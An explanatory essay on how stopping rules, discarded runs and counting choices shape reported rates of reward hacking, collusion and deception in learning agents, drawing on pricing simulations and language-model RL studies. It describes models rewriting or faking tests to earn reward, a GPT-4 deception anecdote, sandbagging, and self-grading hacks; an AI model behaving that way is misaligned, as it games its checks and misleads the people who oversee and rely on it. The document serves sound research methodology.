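# How stopping rules and the choice of runs affect reported rates of misbehaviour in learning agents

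## From a training run to a claim about misbehaviour

A learning agent is a computer program that gets better at a task through practice, usually by trying actions and repeating the ones that score well. Some learn unwanted behaviour. Coding models have learned to rewrite the tests that grade them, and pricing programs have settled on prices above the competitive level. Researchers who study such cases usually report the percentage of training runs in which misbehaviour emerged, or the percentage of a trained model's answers that showed it. That percentage depends on the agent, but also on when the researcher stopped training, what counted as one case, and which runs were counted.

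### How an agent learns

Most of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes as a loop between an agent and an environment. The environment might be a game, a market or a folder of code with tests. The agent has a policy, a rule that turns what it currently observes into an action. The environment then returns a new observation, and a reward function written by the designer turns the result into a number. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum of those numbers. Nobody shows the agent the right action, so it has to explore, which means taking some actions that don't currently look best to find out what they lead to. A simple exploration method, ε-greedy, takes the best-looking action with probability 1 − ε and a random action with probability ε.

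*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual order of training for a language model. The model first learns to predict text, then learns to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and then trains against a reward (reinforcement learning). The reward may come from a second model that predicts human preferences, or from an automatic check such as a set of coding tests.

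A *run* is one training process, from start to stop, with fixed settings and one random seed. The *seed* is the number that determines the random choices in a run, such as data order, exploration and sampling. A *rollout* is one attempt by the agent at a task, and a run contains thousands. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the agent saved at some step of training.

*MLToolBench* (2026), a study of language models that do machine-learning work, includes an experiment with all of these. The researchers trained the same model three times, with seeds 42, 1337 and 2026. Every run started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and made 100 updates on the same 80 training tasks. The seed changed the order of the tasks and the sampling of the rollouts. The researchers tested the last checkpoint of each run, regardless of how it looked.

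The *stopping rule* is the condition that ends a run, so it determines when the researcher measures the agent. A *fixed budget* ends every run after the same number of updates, such as one hundred. Studies of pricing algorithms often use a *stability rule* instead, under which a run has converged once the agent's preferred actions have not changed for a set number of periods. Convergence means, roughly, that learning has settled and further training would change little. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, suggest looking at the learning curve, the plot of performance against training steps. If the curve is still rising, the experiment has probably measured early learning, but if it has been flat for many steps, the experiment has measured final performance.

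### Why identical settings can end differently

Patterson and colleagues name two sources of difference between runs and compare them to nature and nurture. Agents often start with random values in their neural networks, so they differ before they see any data. They then see different data, partly because the environment is random and partly because the agents act differently.

Reinforcement learning is sensitive to early luck because the agent produces its own training data. In Murphy's example, an ε-greedy agent chooses between two actions with ε = 0.1. If it estimates their rewards at 4.90 and 5.10, it takes the second action 95% of the time. If the estimates are 5.05 and 4.95, it takes the first action just as often. A little early luck is enough to shift the estimates that much. Two agents with these different estimates then collect mostly different experience, and learning from it can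 make their behaviour diverge further.

Final results may even fall into separate clumps. Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 agents with one standard algorithm on Mountain Car, a toy problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The average final score was about −425, but most agents ended near −450 and a smaller group near −250, so the average described hardly any of them.

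How much the seed matters varies a lot from case to case. In *MLToolBench*, the three seeds under the simpler of two reward schemes had success rates of 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8% on familiar kinds of task, which is almost no difference. Runs differed more in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), even though the seed set only the starting values of some added weights and the order of the data, and the researchers removed all randomness from the answering. The spread between runs was roughly twice the ±3.4 percentage points of sampling error that a 1,000-question test implies.

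The random seed can determine whether a training run produces a significant increase in misbehaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned twelve open models on insecure code with two seeds each, and compared them with copies fine-tuned on secure code. Two models gave significantly more misaligned answers on both seeds, and three did so on only one. For Llama-3.1-70B, the gap on a ten-point alignment scale was 0.99 with one seed and 2.06 with the other, and only the larger gap was significant. This was supervised fine-tuning on a fixed dataset, so the feedback loop of reinforcement learning can't explain the difference between seeds.

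Still, 0.99 is above zero. A significance threshold sorts results that differ in degree into yes and no, and every count of "runs that misbehaved" depends on a similar threshold.

### What "emergent" covers

Misbehaviour is called emergent here when it results from training although nobody programmed it or asked for it. Lying on instruction is therefore not emergent. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critique from the UK AI Security Institute, raises this objection to a well-known experiment on "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance in tests. The experimenters had trained or instructed the models to get hazardous questions wrong, so the result is consistent with a simpler explanation, that models tend to do what users tell them.

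Three sorts of misbehaviour come up again and again:

- Collusion, among pricing agents, means keeping prices *supracompetitive* (above the level that competing firms would set in equilibrium) through strategies that make undercutting a rival unprofitable.
- Reward hacking means earning reward through a flaw in how a task is scored, without doing the task.
- Deception means misleading someone with false information while holding an accurate picture of the truth; a model that is simply wrong doesn't qualify.

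Reward hacking has the cleanest test of the three. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces an arithmetic puzzle in which the model can edit both its solution and the file that checks it. The proxy reward is 1 if the check passes, and the true reward is 1 if the arithmetic is right. A rollout is a hack if its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0, so no judge has to guess at the model's intentions.

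A similar-sounding term, *emergent misalignment*, is narrower. It refers to broad misbehaviour that appears after training on something narrow, such as cheating on coding tests. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, add two conditions. First, the bad answers must fall outside the subject of the training data. If a model trained on bad medical advice gives more bad medical advice, it has not generalised. Second, the bad answers must reflect a change in behaviour rather than a loss of ability.

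### Existence, frequency and mechanism

"Agents learn to cheat" can mean that an agent has cheated at least once, that agents cheat often, or that a particular feature of training makes them cheat. These are existence, frequency and mechanism claims, and evidence for one may provide very little support for another.

One good case is enough to show that a behaviour exists. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) collects incidents from deployed AI systems and treats them as "real-world proofs of existence" for behaviour previously seen mainly in experiments. Incident reports can support that claim, but they would give a poor estimate of frequency because people don't report uneventful conversations.

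A claim that rests on one case needs a full record of what the humans did. In a famous anecdote, GPT-4 hired a worker on the site TaskRabbit and lied to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model. Nobody published the prompts, so it's hard to say how much of the lie was the model's own.

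To report how often a behaviour occurs, a researcher needs a denominator. They have to define what counts as a case, record every case, including the uninteresting ones, and estimate how often the behaviour would occur by accident. Summerfield and colleagues draw a warning from psychologists' attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, which excited people, but nobody had counted how many sign combinations were meaningless. When Herb Terrace recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had been cueing the signs without noticing.

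A fair objection to counting cases is that if the worry is a catastrophe, one case may be reason enough to act. Summerfield and colleagues reply with the example of a tennis player who calls a good serve out: one bad call can't show whether the player cheated or misjudged the ball. They seem right about what a single case can establish, but that doesn't mean anyone should wait for a precise percentage before taking precautions. People also often fund a larger study because one well-documented case has shown that the behaviour can occur.

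Showing what causes misbehaviour requires a comparison in which only the suspected cause changes. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models on their puzzle by reinforcement learning alone, and two learned to hack. Several of the others also did so when they were first trained to imitate example solutions, about 1.2% of which contained cheating. To test whether the cheating examples were responsible, the researchers fixed the imitation data for three small models at 2,000 examples and varied only the share that cheated, using 5%, 10% and 20%. All three models began hacking later with the 5% share than with the larger shares. The amount of data can't account for this difference because it was the same throughout.

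Even a well-controlled comparison can mislead if each condition has only one run. In *Why2Speak* (2026), three runs with the same reward objective and different seeds gave effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. A researcher who had trained only the second run would have reported an effect in the opposite direction from the other two. Runs with a rival objective gave +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063, and the differences between runs were larger than the difference between the two objectives.

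### What a reported rate is conditional on

It helps to write the reported number out in full:

**reported rate = P(misbehaviour | settings, stopping step, runs kept, unit counted)**

The vertical bar means "given". In practice the researcher estimates this by counting the kept units that misbehave at the stopping step and dividing by all the kept units. (A statistician would grumble that the unit counted isn't really a condition, since it determines what the probability is a probability of. The shorthand is still handy, because a change to any of the four can change the answer.)

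*Settings* include the model, the training data, the reward and the learning rate, and must also include the test for misbehaviour. Domingues and colleagues use a judge model to score each answer from 0 to 100 and count answers scoring below 30 as misaligned. They also check how much their ranking of models changes with cut-offs from 10 to 50. A study with a different judge or cut-off may get a different rate from the same answers.

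The *stopping step* matters because a run that stops before the *onset* of misbehaviour counts as clean. The onset is the first training step at which misbehaviour passes a stated threshold. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the onset varied substantially between set-ups, and no hacking appeared in two of them.

*Runs kept* covers every reason for leaving a run out, from a crash to a disappointing score. Lambert describes how teams train several seeds to get the strongest model. That is sensible for someone shipping a product, but a misbehaviour rate computed from only the best runs doesn't measure how often misbehaviour occurs across all the runs trained.

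The *unit counted* may be a run or a single answer. A *run-level rate* is the share of runs that end in misbehaviour. A *sample-level rate* is the share of rollouts or answers that show it, within one run or pooled over several. A sample-level rate can also be limited to some of the answers. When Khalifa and colleagues moved to ordinary coding problems, they counted hacks only among solutions that passed the visible tests. Otherwise, a model too weak to pass any tests would have had a hacking rate of zero.

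In an invented example, a researcher trains 20 agents, ten under setting A and ten under setting B. All ten A runs converge, and seven of them misbehave. Six of the B runs converge, and one of those misbehaves. The other four B runs have neither converged nor misbehaved when the researcher stops them. At the halfway checkpoints, 3 of the 20 agents misbehave. Setting A earns more reward, so the researcher considers it the better setting.

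| What the researcher reports | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All runs, at the halfway checkpoint | 3 of 20 | 15% |
| All runs, at the end | 8 of 20 | 40% |
| Converged runs only, at the end | 8 of 16 | 50% |
| Better setting only, at the end | 7 of 10 | 70% |

All four rates are correct, and no data were faked. The same data could lead to one headline that misbehaviour "emerged in 70% of runs" and another that put the rate at 15%.

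The increase from 15% to 40% comes from longer training, since at least five of the eight misbehaving runs began misbehaving after the halfway point. The increase from 40% to 50% comes entirely from dropping four clean runs, which might not have stayed clean. If the researcher had let those four train until they converged, and the other sixteen had not changed, the final count would have been between 8 and 12 out of 20, or 40% to 60%.

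Even the 40% rate for all runs depends on how many runs used each setting. It gives equal weight to the 70% rate under A and the 10% rate under B because the researcher happened to launch equal numbers of each. With fifteen A runs and five B runs, and the same rate within each setting, the overall rate would have been 55%.

Counting rollouts would give yet another rate. Suppose each of the eight misbehaving agents cheats in half of its rollouts, the other twelve never cheat, and the researcher samples the same number of rollouts from every agent. The pooled sample-level rate is then 20%, half the run-level rate of 40%.

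## When a pricing algorithm is said to have converged

In the invented example, counting only the converged runs raised the misbehaviour rate from 40% to 50%. Economists who simulate pricing algorithms usually measure prices and profits only after a run has converged, so their results depend on how they define convergence. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known experiment of this kind, and later studies have used its definition of convergence.

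### Two sellers and fifteen prices

Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 per unit to make. In each period, both firms set their prices at the same time. Most customers buy the cheaper product, some prefer the more expensive one, and some buy nothing.

The competitive benchmark for this market is the Bertrand–Nash equilibrium, in which each firm charges the price that maximises its own single-period profit, given the other's price. The monopoly benchmark is the price that maximises the firms' joint profit. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022), a critique of the experiment, puts the competitive price at 1.47, with a profit of 0.223 per firm, and the monopoly price at 1.93, with a profit of 0.338.

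The firms know none of this. Each leaves its pricing to a Q-learning agent, which picks from 15 evenly spaced prices between about 1.43 and 1.97. The agent remembers the two prices from the previous period, and that pair is its *state*, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 states. For every state s and price a, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future profit from charging a now and its best-looking prices afterwards. That makes 225 × 15 = 3,375 estimates, or cells. After each period the agent updates only the cell it has just used:

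**new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]**

Here π is the profit just earned, s′ is the new state, and the last term is the agent's best estimate in that state. The learning rate α sets how much weight the agent gives to new evidence. The discount factor δ is 0.95, so a profit one period away counts 95% as much as the same profit today.

The agents explore by charging a random price with probability e^(−βt) in period t. Their prices are completely random at first, and β sets how quickly this probability falls. In the experiment's main case, β is 4 × 10⁻⁶, so the probability is 67% after 100,000 periods and 1.8% after a million.

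### The stability rule and the profit gain

No theorem guarantees that two Q-learning agents will converge when they learn against each other, so Calvano and colleagues checked for convergence during each run. They treated a run as converged once both agents' preferred price in each of the 225 states had stayed the same for 100,000 periods in a row. They stopped the run at that point, or after one billion periods if it had not converged.

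They then computed the profit gain:

**Δ = (π̄ − πN) / (πM − πN)**

In this formula, π̄ is the average profit per firm at convergence, πN is the competitive profit and πM is the monopoly profit. Δ is 0 when average profit is at the competitive level and 1 when it is at the monopoly level. The researchers combined each of 100 values of α with each of 100 values of β and did 1,000 runs per combination. The average Δ ranged from 0.7 to 0.9.

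Den Boer and colleagues point out that Δ has no value for a run that fails the stability rule. These missing values could distort the average if many runs failed, but they have little effect here because nearly every run converged. If one run in a thousand failed and the rest averaged 85%, counting the failed run as zero would lower the average by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

The meaning of "converged" is a bigger problem than which runs were left out. The rule applies to strategies, so prices can keep changing in a converged run. In the main case, 64% of runs ended with constant prices, 24% alternated between two pairs of prices, and 12% followed longer cycles. The rule also does not require the strategies to be good ones. Each agent's strategy was a best response to the other's in only about half of the runs, although the average loss from falling short was just 0.2%.

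Researchers in reinforcement learning often say that an agent has converged once its reward stays above some threshold. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) rejects this definition for pricing because the threshold could amount to requiring high prices, and a study that selects runs for high prices can't then report high prices as a finding. For agents that choose from a continuous range of prices, the same paper suggests tracking the average policy or the variation in the prices charged. *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024) uses a different threshold rule and averages profits from the point at which every firm has passed it. This rule is explicitly meant to pick out the phases of a run that qualify as collusion, so it is partly circular in the same way.

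The 100,000-period requirement was also a choice. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2018) required only 25,000 in an earlier version of the paper. That version reported a Δ anywhere from 40% to 99%, but it also covered a much wider range of learning rates and a slightly different market, so the later version's narrower range can't be attributed to the longer rule.

### Stability when exploration fades

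An agent's preferred prices may stop changing because it has seen so much evidence that a little more makes no difference, or because it no longer gets any evidence about the alternatives. The stability rule counts both cases as convergence.

It's possible to calculate how much exploration the rule leaves room for. The expected number of random moves in a period is just the probability of one, e^(−βt). Adding this up over a window of L periods that starts at period t gives, almost exactly:

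**expected random moves per agent = e^(−βt) × (1 − e^(−βL)) / β**

With β = 4 × 10⁻⁶ and L = 100,000, the result depends enormously on when the window starts.

| Window starts at period | Chance of a random move at the start | Expected random moves per agent in the window |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 82,420 |
| 500,000 | 13.5% | 11,150 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.8% | 1,510 |
| 2,000,000 | 0.03% | 28 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0006% | 0.5 |

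The random moves in the window could reach fewer than half of the agent's 3,375 cells at one million periods, and fewer than 1% at two million. In the other 99,972 or so periods of the window at two million, the agent charges its preferred price, and once prices have settled this mostly updates the same one or two cells.

So most of the 225 states pass the test by default. If the agents don't visit a state, their estimates there don't change, and neither does the preferred price. A random move does take the pair through a few other states before they return to their usual prices (after a median of five periods, according to the online appendix by Calvano and colleagues (2020)). But 28 such excursions in 100,000 periods are too few to test those states well.

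The reported runs took about 400,000 periods to converge when exploration faded fastest (β = 2 × 10⁻⁵), and 850,000 on average with β = 10⁻⁵ and a mid-range learning rate. Halving β therefore roughly doubled the time, as one would expect if runs converge only once exploration has almost died out. With β = 10⁻⁵, each agent makes about 35 random moves in a stable window from period 750,000 to 850,000.

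*Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (Ye, 2025) used the same stability rule in a different market, with β = 4 × 10⁻⁶. Runs took an average of 1.7 million periods at one constant level of demand, 1.9 million at the other, and 2.3 million when demand varied. By the formula, a stable window ending at those times contains about 137, 61 and 11 random moves per agent.

These counts are correct only if the reported times include the stable window, and researchers don't always say whether they do. The online appendix reports convergence "in just 5,000 periods" for agents without memory. No run can pass a 100,000-period test in 5,000 periods, so that figure must either exclude the window or come from a shorter test.

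Calvano and colleagues openly state that "convergence is achieved only when experimentation is nearly terminated", and they give a sensible reason. While one agent still charges many random prices, the other can't settle on a best response, because the behaviour it is responding to keeps changing. They illustrate this with an exploration rate of 14% after 100,000 periods at β = 10⁻⁵, but the formula gives 37%. The 14% figure belongs to β = 2 × 10⁻⁵, the value in the 2018 version. The error doesn't weaken their argument, since a higher exploration rate disturbs the other agent's learning even more.

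### The same game with two prices

With 15 prices there are far too many strategies to list, so nobody can say which equilibria the agents might have reached. Den Boer and colleagues therefore allowed only two prices, the competitive one and the monopoly one. Each firm earns 0.3375 if both charge the monopoly price and 0.2229 if both charge the competitive price. If only one undercuts, it earns 0.3679 and its rival earns 0.1180. This is a prisoner's dilemma with four states and 16 possible strategies per agent, which makes 256 pairs of strategies, few enough for a computer to check them all.

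They found three equilibria, depending on how much the agents explore:

- *All defect*: always charge the low price.
- *Grim trigger*: charge the high price only if both firms did so last time. One low price from either firm ends the high prices for good, unless both happen to explore their way back.
- *Win-stay, lose-shift*: charge the high price if both firms charged the same price last time, and the low price otherwise. After a price cut, both firms charge the low price once and then return to the high one.

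Den Boer and colleagues count the last two as collusive, since both strategies answer a price cut with a low price.

The collusive equilibria don't exist at the start of a run, because rewarding or punishing a rival is pointless when it sets most of its prices at random. At δ = 0.95, grim trigger becomes an equilibrium only once the exploration rate falls below 51.5%, and win-stay, lose-shift only below 29.2%. With β = 10⁻⁴, the rate falls below those levels at periods 6,633 and 12,308. A run that stopped at period 5,000 could not have settled into a collusive equilibrium, even if the agents could have learned to collude later.

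The agents' strategies followed this timetable in 1,000 simulations. By the end, 41% of the runs had reached win-stay-lose-shift, 2.4% had reached grim trigger and 3.6% had reached all defect. The remaining runs, about 53%, had settled on pairs of strategies that were not equilibria. Yet both firms were charging the high price about 75% of the time, so a substantial part of the high pricing came from runs outside the collusive equilibria.

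Moving from low prices to win-stay, lose-shift takes luck, because both agents have to explore and try the high price in the same period. The chance of this is the exploration rate squared, divided by four, which is about 2.1% at period 12,308 but only 0.008% at period 40,000. One such coincidence is often not enough, because an agent that tries the high price alone earns 0.1180 and lowers its estimate of that price's value again. There is therefore a limited time when a collusive equilibrium exists and the agents still explore enough to find it.

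A larger β shortens that time. Den Boer and colleagues varied β and counted the runs that ended in either collusive equilibrium. The second column below follows from the formula above, since an agent is expected to make about 1/β random moves over an endless run.

| β | Random moves per agent, whole run | Win-stay, lose-shift possible from period | Share of runs ending in a collusive equilibrium |
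|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 1,000,000 | 1,230,860 | 0.55 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 | 123,086 | 0.54 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 | 12,309 | 0.46 |
| 10⁻³ | 1,000 | 1,231 | 0.16 |
| 10⁻² | 100 | 123 | 0.01 |

Every run in this table converged. One researcher could report collusion in 55% of runs and another in 1%, and both could truthfully add that all of their runs had converged. Sampling error can't explain the gap, because it is at most three percentage points either way. (It may well explain why the 46% here differs from the 43% in the main simulation, which used the same β.)

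These β values can't be compared directly with those in the 15-price experiment, where the same number of random moves has to cover 3,375 cells instead of eight. A crude comparison is the number of random moves per cell. The main case of the 15-price experiment, with β = 4 × 10⁻⁶, allows about 74, while the two-price game allows 125 at β = 10⁻³ and 12.5 at β = 10⁻². By this measure, the 15-price agents did not explore especially thoroughly, even though their β was much smaller.

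### The case for slow fading

One could use the same table to defend the original design. If agents explore too little to learn the game, their failure to collude is weak evidence of what better-trained agents would do. The collusive share also levels off at about 55% as β falls, which suggests that the result at low β doesn't depend on one lucky setting.

Calvano and colleagues chose their range of β on similar grounds. They estimated how often an agent would visit each cell by chance, which requires a random price from both firms in one period and another from the agent in the next. At the fastest fading they allowed, each cell would get about four such visits. With α = 0.25, the agent's arbitrary starting estimate would still make up more than 30% of the cell's estimated value after four updates. In the main case, each cell would get about 20 visits, and the starting estimate's share would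 drop to 3%.

They also used a check that doesn't rely on stability. After each run, they held one agent's final strategy fixed, calculated the true best response to it, and compared that with what the other agent had learned. Best responses were much more common when exploration faded slowly. This check gives better evidence of learning than 100,000 periods without a change in strategy, because it would expose an agent whose strategy was stable only because it had stopped exploring. However, it mainly covers the states that the agents reach at the end of a run. The agents almost never played best responses in every state, and whether their strategies really punish price cuts is a separate dispute.

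Exploration that fades slowly differs from exploration that never ends. Den Boer and colleagues tried a constant exploration rate of 10% in the two-price game and found substantially less collusion. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) also cites work by Abada and colleagues in which Q-learning agents with enough exploration did not collude. High prices may therefore depend on agents exploring plenty at first and then stopping.

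### How a price locks in

Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, proved when high prices will last after exploration ends. In their model the agents explore until a deadline and then always charge their preferred price. Suppose that, at the deadline, two conditions hold for every agent:

- The high price has the highest estimate, both in the state the agents happen to be in and in the state where everyone charges the high price.
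- In that second state, no other price has an estimate above the value of charging the high price forever, which is π/(1 − δ).

Then every agent charges the high price from that point on. The theorem also applies without a deadline if exploration fades as fast as e^(−βt), because such exploration ends after a finite number of periods with probability one.

Both conditions are about the agents' estimates, which may be wrong. With the two-price payoffs and δ = 0.95, charging the high price forever is worth 0.3375/0.05 = 6.75. Against a rival that never retaliates, undercutting once and then returning to the high price is worth 0.3679 + 0.95 × 6.75 = 6.78, so undercutting is more profitable. But if the agent's estimate for undercutting is 6.5 and the high price ranks first, the agent will never undercut again. It will therefore never correct this underestimate, and its preferred price will pass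 a stability test of any length.

The outcome may even be settled before exploration ends. Chica and colleagues calculate the most that the remaining updates could change any estimate. Roughly, if the estimate for the high price exceeds the estimate for every alternative in every state by more than twice that amount, no sequence of random prices can reverse that ranking.

They also show that agents whose estimates all start at zero can lock in a high price through random exploration alone. This is an existence claim in the sense used earlier. For two firms and 15 prices, their lower bound on the probability is at most 1 in 50,625, and they say it doesn't estimate how often lock-in occurs. The competitive price can lock in the same way as long as it earns a profit, so the theorem gives no reason to expect high prices in particular.

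If an agent explores enough to try undercutting many times and its estimate of the value of undercutting is still low at lock-in, the estimate probably reflects what happened when it undercut, but if it has hardly ever tried, the estimate is mostly left over from the start of training. The stability rule produces the same result in both cases, and only the number of visits to the relevant cells can distinguish them.

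### What a fixed budget would change

With a fixed budget, every run would have a Δ, and no agent would get extra training because it was slow to settle. But the researcher would have to choose the budget to suit β. After one million periods, agents with β = 10⁻⁵ have practically stopped exploring, while agents with β = 10⁻⁶ still charge a random price 37% of the time. The stability rule adjusts to such differences automatically, which helps when a study covers 100 values of β.

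If training stops too early, high profits may not reflect learning. The 15 prices lie mostly above the competitive level, so even random pricing is profitable. Den Boer and colleagues calculate an average profit of 0.2799 per firm when both agents choose at random, a Δ of about 50%. A researcher who stopped after 1,000 periods would find agents halfway to monopoly profits before they had learned much. To address this, Calvano and colleagues compare the profit gain during training with what agents would earn if they charged the competitive price whenever they weren't exploring. Profits rose above that benchmark long before convergence. Another remedy is to save a checkpoint, switch exploration off and measure the prices the agents then choose.

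The two rules should agree if the runs are long enough. At β = 4 × 10⁻⁶, an agent has about 4,600 random moves left after one million periods, 84 after two million and fewer than two after three million. Stopping every run at three million periods would therefore give almost the same strategies as waiting for 100,000 stable periods. The late stability is genuine in one respect, because further training on the same schedule would change very little.

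When Calvano and colleagues paired converged agents with new partners and switched off exploration, the average profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time. The original strategies had been stable only against the partner each agent had trained with.

The choice of rule also depends on whether the speed of learning matters. If a period lasts five minutes, 850,000 periods take about eight years. Den Boer and colleagues add that, at δ = 0.95, all profits after the first 165 periods make up less than 0.1% of the total that the agents are supposed to maximise. During those 165 periods, the agents set prices almost entirely at random. The stability rule is suitable for studying what such agents eventually learn, but a regulator who wants to know what customers would pay in the first year needs a fixed budget of one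 year.

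## How training length changes the rate of reward hacking

A run with pricing agents can continue until their strategies stop changing. Training a language model costs far more, so researchers usually fix the number of steps in advance. If they stop at step 200, they miss any cheating that would have begun at step 300.

A language model learns a hack in two stages. It first has to produce the hack by chance in one of its rollouts, and the reward then makes the hack more common. How long this takes varies between runs, even when the settings are identical.

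### Finding the hack

Suppose a hack has probability p in each rollout, and a run has T steps with n rollouts each. The chance that the run never samples the hack is:

**P(never sampled) = (1 − p)^(n × T)**

Suppose each rollout has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a particular hack, and each training step uses 256 rollouts, such as 16 attempts at each of 16 problems. A 24-step run contains 6,144 rollouts, and about 54% of such runs never sample the hack. A 400-step run contains 102,400 rollouts, and only about 1 in 28,000 such runs never samples it.

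| Probability of the hack per rollout | Never sampled in 24 steps | In 100 steps | In 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 54% | 7.7% | 0.004% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 94% | 77% | 36% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 97% | 90% |

The formula depends on the total number of rollouts, so the number of steps is a poor measure of training length here. With 1,024 rollouts per step instead of 256, only 8.6% of 24-step runs would miss the 1-in-10,000 hack.

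Testing the model before training doesn't help much either. A test of 1,000 rollouts would miss a 1-in-10,000 hack about 90% of the time. The formula also assumes that p stays fixed until the hack first appears. In a real run, rewards for honest solutions also change p, and may lower it before the model first tries the hack.

### How reward amplifies it

A single lucky hack may have no effect on training if the model's other attempts at the same problem earn the same reward. Many coding studies train with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares each rollout's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem. GRPO makes a rollout more likely if it earned more than the average, and the size of the update depends on how many standard deviations above the average it was.

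Suppose a hack earns the same reward as a correct solution, and a failed attempt earns less. If one of 16 attempts hacks and the other 15 fail, the hack's reward is 3.9 standard deviations above the average, so training strongly reinforces it. If the other 15 are correct, all 16 attempts earn the same reward and training doesn't reinforce the hack. Training therefore reinforces hacks most on problems that the model can't yet solve correctly.

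A simple model of this stage multiplies the odds of hacking by a constant k at every step, where the odds are the probability of hacking divided by the probability of not hacking:

**new odds = k × old odds**

If the hacking rate starts at 1 in 10,000 and k is 1.1, it reaches 1.2% after 50 steps, 11% after 75, 51% after 97 and 90% after 120. A researcher who stopped at step 50 would find about three hacks among 256 rollouts, compared with about 230 at step 120.

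| Starting rate | k | Steps until half of rollouts hack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.05 | 189 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 | 97 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.2 | 51 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.05 | 142 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 | 73 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.2 | 38 |

In this model, a tenfold higher starting rate brings the halfway mark only 24 steps sooner at k = 1.1. An agent that starts with ten times as many hacks as another can still reach that mark later if its k is 1.05 and the other's is 1.1.

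The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, is a more general version of this arithmetic. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's frequency equals the covariance between the trait and reproductive success, divided by average reproductive success. Applied to the constant-k model, it gives a change per step of p(1 − p)(k − 1) / [1 + p(k − 1)]. With k = 1.1, that is 0.001 percentage points when 1 in 10,000 rollouts hack, and 2.4 points when half do. A short run can therefore end with almost no visible hacking even though k is the same as in a longer run.

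*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests the Price equation on reinforcement learning, first on a small artificial policy and then on small language models. In the artificial case, the reward depended only on the quality of an action, but traits correlated with high quality still became more common, and traits correlated with low quality became rarer. So training may spread a habit even if nobody rewarded it.

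Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test arguments that have mostly been qualitative. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, assuming that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers between tasks at least as well as task-specific skills do. If that's right, 400 steps on one kind of problem could produce a quite different amount of reward-seeking from 400 steps on fifty kinds.

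The simple model's weakest assumption is that k is constant. Geodesic, an AI alignment research group, uses a toy model in which the push to each action is its probability times its advantage (how much better than average it scores). A rare hack gets a small push because the agent seldom samples it. Suppose the only two options are an honest attempt, which succeeds 80% of the time, and a hack that always works. The log odds of the hack then grow at a rate proportional to 2 × 0.2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the hack's probability. A hack that starts at 1 in 10,000 therefore takes almost ten times as long to become dominant as one that starts at 1 in 1,000. With a constant k, it would take 24 extra steps.

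In Geodesic's simulations, a policy with a low initial chance of hacking learned the honest solution first. With more training it switched to the hack, which still earned 25% more reward on average. If the model could solve every problem honestly, the hack would have no advantage, and there would be no particular reason to expect more hacking with longer training.

Luck matters in these simulations too, because policies with the same starting point ended in different places depending on which actions they happened to sample in the first few steps. Geodesic warns that none of this proves that language models behave the same way, but a small experiment in Zhong (2026), *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, suggests that they can. Zhong trained a two-billion-parameter model 60 times on the same prompts in the same order and let it choose its own reward from 0 to 9, with one wording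 of the reward question in half of the runs and another wording in the rest. After 600 steps, some models claimed to have feelings, one produced hyphenated word salad, and one hacked its own grading by announcing that its answer deserved full marks. Most coding tasks wouldn't produce such a wide spread, since a fixed reward pulls runs towards the same few solutions.

### When hacking took over in 325 runs

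In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) measured how long the whole process takes. They trained language models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters on programming puzzles, in 325 runs with more than 19.3 million rollouts in total. The runs covered 33 *recipes*, which are combinations of starting model, problems, problem order and settings such as the learning rate.

In 305 of the runs, the prompt said that a function called run_tests() would check the solution but didn't show the function's code, so the model could write its own lenient version and pass. In the other 20, the model saw a few example tests and could hard-code the answers. One such program returned memorised numbers for three grid sizes and zero for every other size. In both set-ups, a successful hack received the same reward as a correct program.

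Deng and colleagues define onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled rollouts hack, which is a high threshold. In the constant-k model above, with k = 1.1 and a starting rate of 1 in 10,000, onset comes at step 97 with a 50% threshold but at step 66 with a 5% threshold. A run that stopped at step 80 would therefore count as a case of hacking only under the 5% threshold.

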